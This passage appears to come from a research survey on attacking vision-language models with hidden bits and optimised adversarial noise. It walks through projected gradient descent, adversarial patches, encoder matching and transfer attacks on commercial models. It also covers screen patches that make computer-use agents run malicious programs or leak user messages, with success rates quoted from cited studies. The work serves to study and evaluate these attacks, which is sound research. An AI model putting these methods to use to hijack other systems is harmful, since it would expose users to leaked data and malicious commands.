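They print one example in which GPT-4o seems to read the bits. It first returned gibberish, then answered "Cat" after a revised prompt specified the length as 24 bits. But a common three-letter word is easy to guess, and one success is weak evidence without a record of the failures. Image scaling is another reason for doubt. According to OpenAI's guide, at high detail the service scales images for GPT-4o until the shorter side is 768 pixels. That would scramble the lowest bits of any picture that wasn't already that size.

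### Agents that can run code

An agent with code tools and the original file can read a message hidden in the lowest bits even if its vision encoder can't decode it. It can write a short program that collects those bits and prints them as text. The message then comes back as a tool result, just like a comment field printed by ExifTool.

The agent first has to learn that the image contains a hidden message and how to extract it. If the attacker puts these instructions in visible text or in metadata, they are themselves an injection, which has to succeed before the hidden one can do anything. The attacker gains concealment, because a filter that checks the prompt and the picture won't find the harmful part. Li and colleagues used this approach to get jailbreaks past the filters of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and two Gemini 2.0 models, with success rates of up to 99%, but in their tests the user was the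 attacker and supplied the extraction tool.

Sinha and Chavan tested something closer to an indirect injection, though without images. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, they hid payloads in arrays of numbers that software later turned back into fragments of text, and ran 14,400 attacks on three commercial language models. A filter that caught the payload in plain English missed it when it was encoded as numbers. The attack still leaked content in 94.3% of cases under the strongest text-filter defence in the main experiment.

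## How can optimised noise steer a vision encoder?

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel value affects the model's answer and adjust the pixels until the model gives the answer they want. Unlike a message in the lowest bits, this optimised noise doesn't require the vision encoder to have learned a code.

Most of the basic research dates from 2023 and used small open models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Nearly all of it was white-box, meaning the attacker had full access to the model's weights, and an image that controls one of these models may have no effect on a closed one.

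### What the attacker minimises

The attacker starts by choosing a target text y of m tokens, such as a sentence recommending a website. A number called the loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce that text:

L(δ) = − Σ log p(y_j | x_p, x_v + δ, y_1, …, y_{j−1}), summed over j = 1, …, m,

where x_v is the original image, x_p the user's request and δ the change to the pixels. Each p is the probability of the next correct token, on the assumption that the model has already produced the earlier ones. Suppose a target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of getting all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the loss is −log 0.09, or about 2.4. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the target.

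The attacker then looks for the change that solves

minimise L(δ) subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

With a perturbation budget ε of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual method is projected gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, and each slope gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Software calculates all the slopes in one backward pass through the model. Developers use the same calculation to train models, but they adjust the weights and leave the images alone, while the attacker does the opposite. The loop goes as follows:

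1. Start with δ at zero or at small random values.
2. Run the model on the changed image and the request, and calculate the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ.
4. Move every pixel value one small step α against its slope: δ ← δ − α × sign(g).
5. Bring any change larger than ε back to ε, and any pixel value below 0 or above 255 back into range. This is the projection.
6. Repeat until the model produces the target or the steps run out.

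With a step of 1/255, a pixel value of 120 falls by 1 at each step if its slope stays positive. It reaches 112 after eight steps and stays there. At the end, the attacker rounds the values to whole numbers so that an ordinary image file can store them.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose that a score inside the model were simply a weighted sum of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. To raise the score, the attacker increases every value that has a positive weight by ε and decreases every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the effects then point the same way. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, the score changes by

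ε × Σ|w_i| = (8/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds of one answer against another, adding 4.7 multiplies the odds by about 110. This would raise an answer's probability from 2% to about 70%, although no pixel value has changed by more than 3% of its range.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because about half of its changes would push the score the wrong way. If all the weights have the same size, its typical effect is (8/255) × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012. The optimised noise is nearly 400 times as effective, which explains why ordinary camera grain doesn't control a model's answers.

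In a real encoder, unlike a weighted sum, the slopes change as the picture changes, so the attacker recalculates them at each step instead of making one large move.

### Faint noise or a visible patch

An adversarial patch affects far fewer pixels but can change each one much more. In the simplified example, a patch of 60 by 60 pixels contains 10,800 colour values. If they start at mid-grey, each can move by about 0.5, which gives a total of 10,800 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 5.4. So a patch covering 7% of the picture can have about the same effect as faint noise over all of it.

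In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) compared the two on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model built on Llama 2. In one attack, the image had to make the model answer every request with the same sentence, an invitation to download a guide from a malicious site. In another, it had to make the model write a command that would email the user's message to the attacker. They tested the fixed-sentence attack on 1,000 requests that they had not used in the optimisation, and counted only exact matches as successes.

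| What the attacker may change | Fixed sentence | Leaked message |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Whole image, 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| Whole image, 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| Whole image, 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| Fixed patch, 40 pixels wide (3% of the image) | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels wide (7%) | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels wide (20%) | 100% | 92% |
| Moving patch, 120 pixels wide (29%) | 0% | 0% |
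| Moving patch, 160 pixels wide (51%) | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels wide (80%) | 99% | 36% |

When Bailey and colleagues optimised noise to make a model output a fixed sentence, the attack never worked with pixel changes limited to 2/255 but almost always worked at 4/255. Ruizhe Zhu's noise, which was optimised on other models and transferred to the target, did far worse even at 32/255, probably in large part because Bailey and colleagues had the target's own gradients.

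A patch suits an attacker who controls only part of what the model receives, such as one picture on a web page. The patch must be much larger if its position is unknown. When Bailey and colleagues put it in a random position in each training and test image, it had to cover about half the picture to work reliably.

### Why text is harder to optimise

Gradient descent suits images because an attacker can change a pixel value slightly and get an image that works slightly better as an attack. In text, no token lies 1% of the way from "invoice" to "transfer", so the attacker has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to what a swap will do.

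An image also gives the attacker more to adjust than text does. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two for MiniGPT-4, which turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such pictures, but only 10^128 texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The attacker can make use of the extra options because there is a slope for every pixel value; the number of options alone wouldn't make the search easy. Qi and colleagues' text attack took about 12 times as much computation as their image attack and mostly did worse. They point out that nothing in theory guarantees this difference and that better text methods could narrow it.

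Weak text attacks can make a model look safer than it is, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They used brute force to find texts that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare word, then tested whether two automatic attacks could find any text that did the same. A solution always existed, but the better attack found one in only 11.1% of cases, or 30.6% with ten times as many tokens. They conjectured that stronger attacks would succeed where these had failed.

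The conjecture soon proved partly right. Bailey and colleagues used a newer text attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which jailbroke their LLaVA model in 82% of cases. Images did so in 76% of cases with noise limited to 4/255 and 92% at 8/255. But the text attack made the model produce the exact sentence only 13.5% of the time and never made it leak the user's message correctly. The text attack was limited to 32 tokens, which Bailey and colleagues give as the length of an image in LLaVA. The original LLaVA uses 256 tokens for a picture of that size, so the comparison may favour images.

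### Forcing exact words

An attacker who optimises an image towards a fixed target text doesn't always have to specify the whole answer. Carlini and colleagues optimised images only to make the model begin with a toxic phrase, and found that it usually continued in the same way. Repeat-After-Me relies on the same tendency.

Carlini and colleagues started from pictures of random noise and ran up to 500 optimisation steps. The attack succeeded every time on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter. LLaVA needed the smallest changes, averaging 0.86, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the others. (These figures are the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so they aren't comparable with a budget such as 8/255.) The researchers were measuring the models' worst-case behaviour and didn't try to disguise the attack, so the images were easy to recognise as noise.

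In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues used the method for indirect injection, where the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. They used likely requests, such as one to describe the image, in place of the real one. In one demonstration, a picture made the open model PandaGPT reply with a phishing message.

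They also made one forced answer affect the rest of a conversation, which they call dialog poisoning. The image makes the model begin by announcing that it will always follow a certain instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The chat software adds every reply to the conversation history, so when the user asks the next question, the model receives its own announcement as part of the input and acts on it. LLaVA still answered questions about the picture while following the injected instruction.

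The user can read the announcement, however, so the attack isn't well hidden. Bagdasaryan and colleagues present their examples as proofs of concept. They set no limit on the pixel changes and give no success rates. They did find that plain written instructions in the picture had no effect on LLaVA or PandaGPT, which shows that the attack doesn't depend on a model's ability to read.

### Making one picture resemble another

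An attacker can also leave the language model out of the calculation and work only on the vision encoder. They choose a target picture x_t and look for a change that makes the encoder give the original picture nearly the same vectors:

minimise ‖f_vis(x_v + δ) − f_vis(x_t)‖₂ subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε.

If the encoder's output for the noisy image matched its output for the target picture exactly, the language model would receive the same visual tokens for both. The attacker needs only the encoder's weights. This helps in practice because many open VLMs use a public CLIP encoder unchanged.

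In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used this approach to change captions. They paired photographs with unrelated captions, used Stable Diffusion to generate an image from each caption, and optimised each photograph to resemble the generated image, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. For one of the CLIP encoders, the score between the photograph and the unrelated caption rose from 0.142 to 0.302, close to the generated image's score of 0.313. In one example, the open model BLIP-2 described an altered picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

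Matching the photograph directly to the words of the caption produced an even higher score of 0.570, well above the drawing's. Yet when the images were given to other models, the ones matched to drawings produced answers closer to the caption. Zhao and colleagues suspect that matching the words overfitted the image to the surrogate's scores.

In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) found a much larger difference. They asked LLaVA a vague question, such as how to make the things in the picture, and hid the forbidden subject in the image. Images matched to the subject's name as text succeeded in 0.7% of attempts, while those matched to a picture of the name or of the subject itself succeeded in 85%. Image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of CLIP's space, which researchers call the modality gap. Moving an image towards a text vector gives it a vector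 unlike that of any ordinary picture, and the language model was not trained on such vectors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried to match a picture to the vectors of a typed instruction and failed, as did Bailey and colleagues. An attacker therefore does better to turn a phrase into a picture first.

A changed caption alone is usually not prompt injection. An appendix to *Jailbreak in pieces* tests an attack that is closer to it. The user asks for a cover letter, a message about groceries or an email requesting a day off, and an image from a third party makes the model add the attacker's content to what it writes. Depending on the kind of target picture, this worked in 75% to 81% of attempts on LLaVA and 36% to 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, which was worse than LLaVA at understanding images and following instructions.

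An attack succeeded in these tests if the hidden content appeared in the reply. When Shayegani and colleagues instead hid a written command, such as one to reveal the initial prompt, the model sometimes obeyed, but they describe the probability as low. Matching vectors seems to work well for changing what a picture appears to contain, but less reliably for giving commands.

### One image for many questions

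A fixed answer soon looks suspicious if the user asks a specific question. To control a model's behaviour more generally, the attacker can optimise one image over many requests p_i, each with its own desired answer y_i:

minimise Σ L(p_i, x_v + δ, y_i) subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε,

where each L is the loss for producing y_i in reply to p_i. The leaked-message attack by Bailey and colleagues works this way, since the correct output is different for every user.

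Some behaviours are hard to describe with a list of answers. For example, Bailey and colleagues wanted LLaVA to respond as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They recorded the probabilities LLaVA gave each token when a typed instruction told it to do this, then optimised an image to reproduce those probabilities without the instruction. On 20 test questions, the typed instruction worked every time. The image worked in 5% of cases when pixel changes were limited to 8/255, 40% at 32/255 and 85% with no limit.

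Forcing a model to output one sentence took a perturbation budget of only 4/255, but keeping a false fact consistent across different questions took changes large enough to notice. The small budgets often quoted for these attacks apply mainly to simple target outputs.

An image optimised to elicit one kind of harmful output can also elicit others. Qi and colleagues optimised a picture of a panda to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 hateful sentences. When pixel changes were limited to 16/255, the picture also raised the share of answers that helped with violence or crime from 50% to 80%, although none of the 66 sentences contained such help.

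In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed images that influence a model's answers but still let it respond to the question. For each image, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them with a slant, such as a positive tone or a political bias. They used 40% of the question-answer pairs to optimise the image and the rest to test it. The perturbation budget was 32/255, and the optimisation ran for 2,000 steps of 1/255, which took one to three and a half hours per image.

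The table gives the percentage of answers with the desired property for some of the 12 goals. "Typed" means an explicit instruction beside an unmodified image, and "image" means the optimised image alone.

| Goal | MiniGPT-4, typed | MiniGPT-4, image | LLaVA, typed | LLaVA, image | InstructBLIP, typed | InstructBLIP, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 61 | 44 | 68 | 41 | 36 | 43 |
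| Spanish | 79 | 80 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 37 |
| Republican bias | 22 | 45 | 27 | 18 | 13 | 27 |
| Advertisement | 36 | 51 | 9 | 33 | 1 | 49 |
| Malicious link | 11 | 22 | 9 | 25 | 1 | 31 |

Without any attack, 11% to 18% of the answers were positive, and the other rates were zero. The attack did not work for every goal. On LLaVA, the image for a negative tone raised the rate of negative answers only from 3% to 5%.

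The images often worked better than typed instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training these models on image descriptions suppressed abilities that their language models still had, such as speaking Spanish, and that the optimised images brought those abilities back. But all three models were poor at following instructions. On a current model that reliably answers in Spanish when asked, an image could do little better than a typed request.

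The answers also remained plausible. ChatGPT, used as a judge, rated 96% to 98% of them as relevant to the question and the original picture. It rated none of the answers to images made with Qi and colleagues' jailbreak method as relevant, although the same limit on pixel changes applied. Small pixel changes don't guarantee relevant answers, so the attacker has to include sensible answers in the target.

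### Images on an agent's screen

Agents that control a computer usually take screenshots, so an attacker can try to get an image onto the screen, for example as a wallpaper or a social media post. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment. These agents use a screen parser, which draws numbered boxes around buttons and other elements in the screenshot and adds a written list of them to the prompt. The agent's software then resizes the screenshot for the VLM, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which writes commands that the agent runs.

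This added several conditions to the optimisation:

- The changes had to stay inside one region, about a seventh of the screen. Aichberger and colleagues also kept them within a small budget, so their "malicious image patches" are faint, unlike a normal adversarial patch.
- The patch had to avoid the parser's boxes and couldn't cause new boxes to appear.
- The pixel values had to be whole numbers.
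- The changes had to survive resizing, so the loop included an approximate version of the resizing step with usable gradients.

The target text was a complete malicious program. One version, 33 tokens long, filled the computer's memory, and another, 52 tokens long, opened a pornographic website. The optimisation stopped only when every target token had a probability above 99%. If the agent picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, this threshold guarantees only about a 72% chance (0.99^33) of an exact copy of the 33-token program.

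Patches optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. With new requests, they worked between 57% and 100% of the time when the agent always chose the most likely token. They never worked on new screenshots.

Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. The table gives the range of success rates for these more general patches. At temperature 0 the agent always chooses the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities.

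| Test | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screens from the optimisation | 100% | 90–93% |
| New requests and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| The same tests with a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| A new task, several steps in, on new screens | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The new screens differed from the originals only in limited ways. Desktop icons moved but never covered the patch, and other posts on the social media page changed while the attacker's post stayed at the top. In the multi-step test, the researchers inserted the patch directly into the screenshots, so the results don't account for any compression a platform might apply to an upload.

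The patches' success depended heavily on the model. After about 74,000 optimisation steps, one patch worked at least 92% of the time on each of the three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision it was optimised for, but it failed on a fourth version from the same family.

Results on live pages are more modest. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put optimised patches on web pages they controlled and tested them on five open or publicly available models. The attack succeeded end to end in 20.3% of 600 cases. In some of these successes, the agent ran a malicious terminal command and then carried on with the user's task, so a user who only checked the result might not notice anything wrong.

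### Compression, cropping and cameras

JPEG compression damages faint optimised noise much as it damages hidden bits, so the attack often stops working. Zhang and colleagues measured this on MiniGPT-4, with the following percentages of positive and negative answers:

| Image | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 18 | 16 |
| Faint noise | 44 | 33 |
| Faint noise after JPEG compression | 23 | 10 |
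| Visible patch | 54 | 33 |
| Visible patch after JPEG compression | 52 | 26 |

JPEG compression reduced the effect of the faint noise to roughly the level of an unmodified picture but had little effect on the patch. Random noise was a much weaker defence. The attack still worked after it was applied, with 66% positive and 32% negative answers in Zhang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that random noise gave similar results to JPEG.

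Bailey and colleagues also found that moving patches still worked after strong compression and a lot of random noise. These patches developed recognisable shapes, including letters and objects. This makes sense because a pattern that has to work anywhere in the picture can't depend on exact pixel values. The shapes also make the patches easier for a person to notice.

An attacker who expects a certain kind of processing can include it in the optimisation. Instead of minimising the loss for one exact image, they minimise the average loss over many altered versions:

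minimise E_t[L(t(x_v + δ))],

where t is a randomly chosen alteration, such as a shift or a level of compression, and E_t is the average over those choices. The moving patch is an example, with random positions as the alterations. The attacker usually pays for this robustness with larger changes. Zhang and colleagues regard an attack that survives such processing and also stays hidden as an open problem. How well stronger defences do, including robust encoders and smoothing, depends on the same trade-off.

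Cropping can remove part of the noise, and it also shifts what remains. In LLaVA, cropping five pixels from the left edge changes which pixels fall in each of the encoder's 14-by-14-pixel squares. If the software then enlarges the picture to its original size, it also recalculates the pixel values. Noise designed to work despite such shifts may need to cover much more of the image. The moving patch had to cover 51% of it, compared with 7% for a patch that stayed in place.

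Faint noise is even less likely to survive being photographed from a print or a screen. The camera changes the angle, focus, lighting and colours, and adds its own noise. A shadow or a slightly different exposure can easily change a pixel by more than an attack with a budget of 8/255 can. Zhao and colleagues tested only digital files fed directly into the models, and left attacks through a camera to future work. The other white-box results also largely describe what an attacker can do when the file reaches the model almost unchanged.

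## Does optimised noise work on models with secret weights?

Companies keep the weights of the leading commercial models secret, so an attacker has to optimise the noise on open surrogate models and hope that it also works on the commercial ones. Some researchers report success rates above 70% on recent commercial models, while others who tried similar methods had almost no success. Most of the high rates come from tests in which the noise only had to change how a model described a picture.

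### From wrong descriptions to chosen ones

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, ran an early test on a commercial model, Google's chatbot Bard. They added noise to 100 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and asked Bard to describe them. One version of the noise moved the image's vectors in three open vision encoders as far as possible from the originals. The other made three open VLMs more likely to produce a particular sentence. Bard got the main object wrong in 22% of cases with the encoder version and 10% with the sentence version. Dong and colleagues suspect that the encoder version worked better because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do.

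The images from the encoder version also misled GPT-4V in 45% of cases, Microsoft's Bing Chat in 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86%. Bing Chat rejected another 30% because it detected noise. Using several surrogates seemed to help. In a trial with 20 images, noise prepared on any one encoder misled Bard at most once, while noise prepared on all three misled it four times.

These attacks made the descriptions wrong but didn't control them. Bard took a stone castle for two men, which was not a result anyone had chosen. To get a particular description, the attacker can pick a target picture x_t and make several encoders represent the photograph like that target:

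minimise Σ w_m [1 − cos(f_m(x_v + δ), f_m(x_t))], summed over the surrogates m, subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε,

where f_m is one surrogate's vision encoder and w_m its weight in the sum. This is the encoder matching described earlier, applied to several encoders at once. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced a version called M-Attack. In one of its set-ups, M-Attack steered descriptions in 85% of cases on GPT-4o, 76% on Gemini 2.0 and 17% on Claude 3.5.

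Later methods mainly try to stop the noise from fitting the quirks of the surrogates. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) varies the image's brightness and colour balance during the optimisation. It matches groups of patches as well as the whole image, and relaxes the match for groups that have no good counterpart in the target picture.

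Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, filter the gradient instead. They split it into coarse and fine patterns and multiply each pattern by (1 − d)^p, where d runs from 0 for the coarsest to 1 for the finest. With p = 2, a pattern halfway along the scale keeps a quarter of its strength. They reason that the finest patterns in a gradient are mostly specific to one surrogate, while coarser ones are more likely to affect other models too.

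Claude resisted early attacks, but later ones often succeed. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Yuan and colleagues also made their largest gains on Anthropic's models, beating the best earlier method by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6. These figures show that newer models are still vulnerable, but not that they are weaker than older ones, because the attacks improved over the same period.

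Most of these attacks compute new noise for every photograph. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single pattern of noise that also works on photographs that were not used to compute it. For those photographs, its success rate was 23.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method on GPT-4o and 19.9 points higher on Gemini 2.0.

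### How close are the descriptions?

In these studies, the same commercial model usually describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a judge model scores how similar the two descriptions are. Yuan and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, so the descriptions can differ a good deal. M-Attack's success rate depends heavily on the standard used. It reached 85% on GPT-4o, but in the same set-up only 14% of the descriptions passed the strictest test for keywords from the target. On that test, the figures were 5% for Gemini 2.0 and 3% for Claude 3.5.

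Two accurate descriptions of the same picture also differ in wording, so part of the gap would occur even if the noise worked perfectly. A useful control would be to apply the same keyword test to the model's description of the target picture itself. Still, the results suggest that the noise often transfers the subject of the target picture but seldom its details.

### CrossMPI and the user's question

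Yang and colleagues tried to use noise to change how a model interprets the user's question as well as the picture. In one test of their CrossMPI method, the user asks whether any cutlery is visible in a photograph. The noise is meant to make the model respond as if the photograph showed a sheep and the user had asked what animal it was.

CrossMPI targets hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the language model passes to the next. Yang and colleagues first looked for the layers that combine the picture with the question. They trained a small classifier on each layer to recognise five dog breeds while the question was about the animal in the picture. Rewording the question then made little difference to the classifiers' accuracy, but asking about a plane reduced it by about 25% in layers 13 to 15 of one MiniGPT-4 model, so they chose those layers for that model.

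The attack then looks for a change Δ_v that solves

minimise L_out + α Σ ‖H_l(x_p, x_v + Δ_v) − H_l(x_p′, x_t)‖² + β L_freq, summed over the chosen layers l.

H_l stands for the hidden states at layer l, x_p for the user's question, x_p′ for the attacker's question and x_t for the attacker's picture. L_out is the usual loss for the attacker's answer, and L_freq penalises very fine noise. The middle term pulls the model's internal state towards the state it would have if asked the attacker's question about the attacker's picture. The program averages the result over the image and five copies, which it scales, rotates, brightens or darkens, blurs or makes noisier.

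CrossMPI also allows larger changes near the important part of the photograph. GPT-5.4-mini writes a one-sentence description, and another program scores each pixel's relevance r to it, from 0 to 1. With d as the pixel's distance from the centre of the relevant area, also scaled from 0 to 1, the pixel's weight and budget are

w = 1 + r − (1 − r)d and ε_pixel = ε(0.7 + 0.3 w/w̄),

where w̄ is the average weight. If w̄ is 1 and ε is 16/255, the most relevant pixel can change by 20.8/255 and an irrelevant one at the far edge by 11.2/255.

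The average success rate of 66.36% mentioned earlier covers six open models and no commercial ones. The next table gives the results, in per cent, on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The rows are the models on which Yang and colleagues prepared the noise, and the columns are the models they targeted.

| Prepared on | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | BLIVA | Qwen2.5-VL |
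|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 100 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 91 | 8 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | 28 | 100 | 75 | 95 | 65 | 3 |
| InstructBLIP | 4 | 9 | 100 | 24 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 5 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 13 |

The 66.36% figure uses the best surrogate for each target. On these photographs, the best surrogates averaged 68%, while the average over all pairs of different models was 37%. An attacker who can't try images on the target can't be sure of picking the best one.

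The high numbers also come from closely related models. MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and BLIVA use the same vision encoder as BLIP-2, so the noise was often tested on an encoder it had already been optimised for. Even with the shared encoder, noise optimised on InstructBLIP rarely worked on MiniGPT-4. Qwen2.5-VL has a different encoder, and noise optimised on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, succeeded in only 13% to 29% of cases across the three sets of photographs.

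CrossMPI's two main refinements, targeting middle layers and varying the noise budget between pixels, made little difference. Noise optimised on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 succeeded on the Vicuna version in 90.2% of cases when it targeted middle layers, compared with 89.2% for early layers and 87.3% for final layers. Giving every pixel the same budget lowered the rate to 88.5%. Matching hidden states may matter more, whichever layers are used. A rival method that only raised the probability of the attacker's answer averaged about 14.5% across the main tests, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

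It is also doubtful that every successful attack changes how the model understands the question. CrossInject's image method makes the encoder represent the photograph like the target picture, and its success rate averaged 41%. On one set of photographs, it succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL 56% of the time, compared with 29% for CrossMPI. A model that mentions a cat when asked about bicycles may have understood the question but mistaken what was in the picture.

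The attack depends on the exact request, which Yang and colleagues call its main limitation. CrossMPI therefore shows that noise can transfer between related open models when the attacker knows the request, but it does not show whether a stranger's picture would work against a commercial assistant.

### CoTTA and chosen sentences

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case with CoTTA, an attack designed to make commercial models produce a chosen sentence. CoTTA first prints the sentence across the centre of the photograph in faint letters and adjusts their size and angle. It then adds noise, optimised so that three surrogate encoders represent the photograph similarly to both a white-on-black picture of the sentence and the sentence as text. The letters and noise together change no pixel value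 by more than 16/255.

The program also changes the target picture during the optimisation. At each step, it moves the picture's vectors closer to those of the sentence and away from those of the attacked photograph, so that the noise doesn't settle on an easy match that works only on the surrogates.

Ding and colleagues compared CoTTA with M-Attack and with a method from *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2025), a study of attacks on web agents by Wu, Shah and colleagues. That method, which Chen and colleagues call ARE and Ding and colleagues call Agent-Attack, matches an image directly to the attacker's text in CLIP's embedding space. The models had to either describe a photograph or answer a school science question about a picture. The attacker's sentences included a recommendation to search for a conference and the answer "None of the above". The table gives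 success rates in per cent.

| Task and attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, CoTTA | 74 | 53 | 81 | 7 |
| Description, M-Attack | 32 | 29 | 65 | 6 |
| Description, ARE | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Question, CoTTA | 82 | 58 | 79 | 2 |
| Question, M-Attack | 49 | 11 | 39 | 0 |
| Question, ARE | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 100 images, but repeating the description task with 1,000 images gave similar results for CoTTA, from 54% on GPT-5 to 73% on Gemini 2.5.

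Ding and colleagues call this their hard criterion and say it requires the exact sentence. But they counted an output as a success if a judge model rated its similarity to that sentence above 0.3. On GPT-4o, the average similarity in the description task was only 0.34. A description that reports the words "Search ICML" in the picture might well pass, although the model would have read the hidden text without obeying it.

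The science questions give better evidence of control. CoTTA's average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.82 and its success rate was 82%, so nearly every success must have matched the target sentence almost perfectly. But "None of the above" is a normal reply to a multiple-choice question, so the model could produce it without leaving the user's task.

CoTTA's success depends mostly on using a picture of the sentence as a target. Without that target, the success rate for descriptions on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 22%. Removing the match to the sentence as text lowered the rate only to 70%, which fits the earlier finding that images match other images better than they match text. Removing the faint letters lowered the rate to 54%. According to Ding and colleagues, the letters alone had little influence unless someone asked the model about text in the picture.

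### Exact tool calls

Chen and colleagues tested three optimised-noise methods in their experiment with scanned documents, where the model had to make an exact tool call or reveal private data while answering an unrelated question. They ran one of these, ARE, for 5,000 steps on four CLIP encoders with no limit on the pixel changes. It never succeeded on any of the six models, three commercial and three open.

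ARE and CoTTA work only on the small images that CLIP accepts, so Chen and colleagues suspected that low resolution might explain why they failed. They built a third attack, TransferEns, using three small open VLMs that accept larger images: Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B. It altered the image to raise the probability that all three would produce the attacker's exact string, again with no limit on the changes. Its success rate was also zero everywhere.

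Two of the six targets, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, were larger models from the same families as the surrogates. TransferEns therefore failed even where an attacker would most expect the noise to transfer. However, Chen and colleagues don't report a success rate for the three surrogates, so it isn't clear whether the noise failed to transfer or never worked well even on the surrogates.

CoTTA did slightly better, succeeding in at most 1% of private-data attacks and at most 10% of tool-call attacks. The 10% was on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also followed instructions in the faintest lettering in the contrast tests, so CoTTA's faint letters may account for some or all of that result.

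In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that universal image jailbreaks hardly transfer between VLMs. These are single images meant to make a model comply with many different harmful requests.

### Is the exact wording the obstacle?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results differ because of the number of possible outputs. A classifier with 1,000 labels has only 1,000 possible outputs, whereas a VLM with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, and perhaps only one of them is the right tool call. Getting the model to describe a sheep in a caption requires far less precision, because many different sentences would work.

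The large number of possible strings doesn't by itself make an attack impossible. White-box attackers face the same number, and Aichberger and colleagues still forced Llama 3.2 Vision to write malicious programs of 33 and 52 tokens. The harder problem is that the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If the noise gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting 20 in a row is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and at 0.5 per token it is about one in a million. White-box optimisation can push every probability close to 1 on one model, but a modest drop in each on another model can make the full string very unlikely.

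This calculation probably overstates how hard it is to force a tool call. The tool's name and format already appear in the prompt, so once a model has started the call, many of the remaining tokens are easy to predict. But an attacker's account number is hard to predict, and one wrong digit makes the attack fail.

The explanation fits the results on captions, where success falls steeply when the test demands more keywords from the target. It also fits CoTTA's success with a short, common answer. But it leaves several results unexplained:

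- A jailbreak doesn't need an exact string, since many different harmful answers would count. Universal image jailbreaks still hardly transferred.
- In the private-data test, the model only had to include the secret in its answer, in any wording. The three noise methods did no better there than on tool calls.
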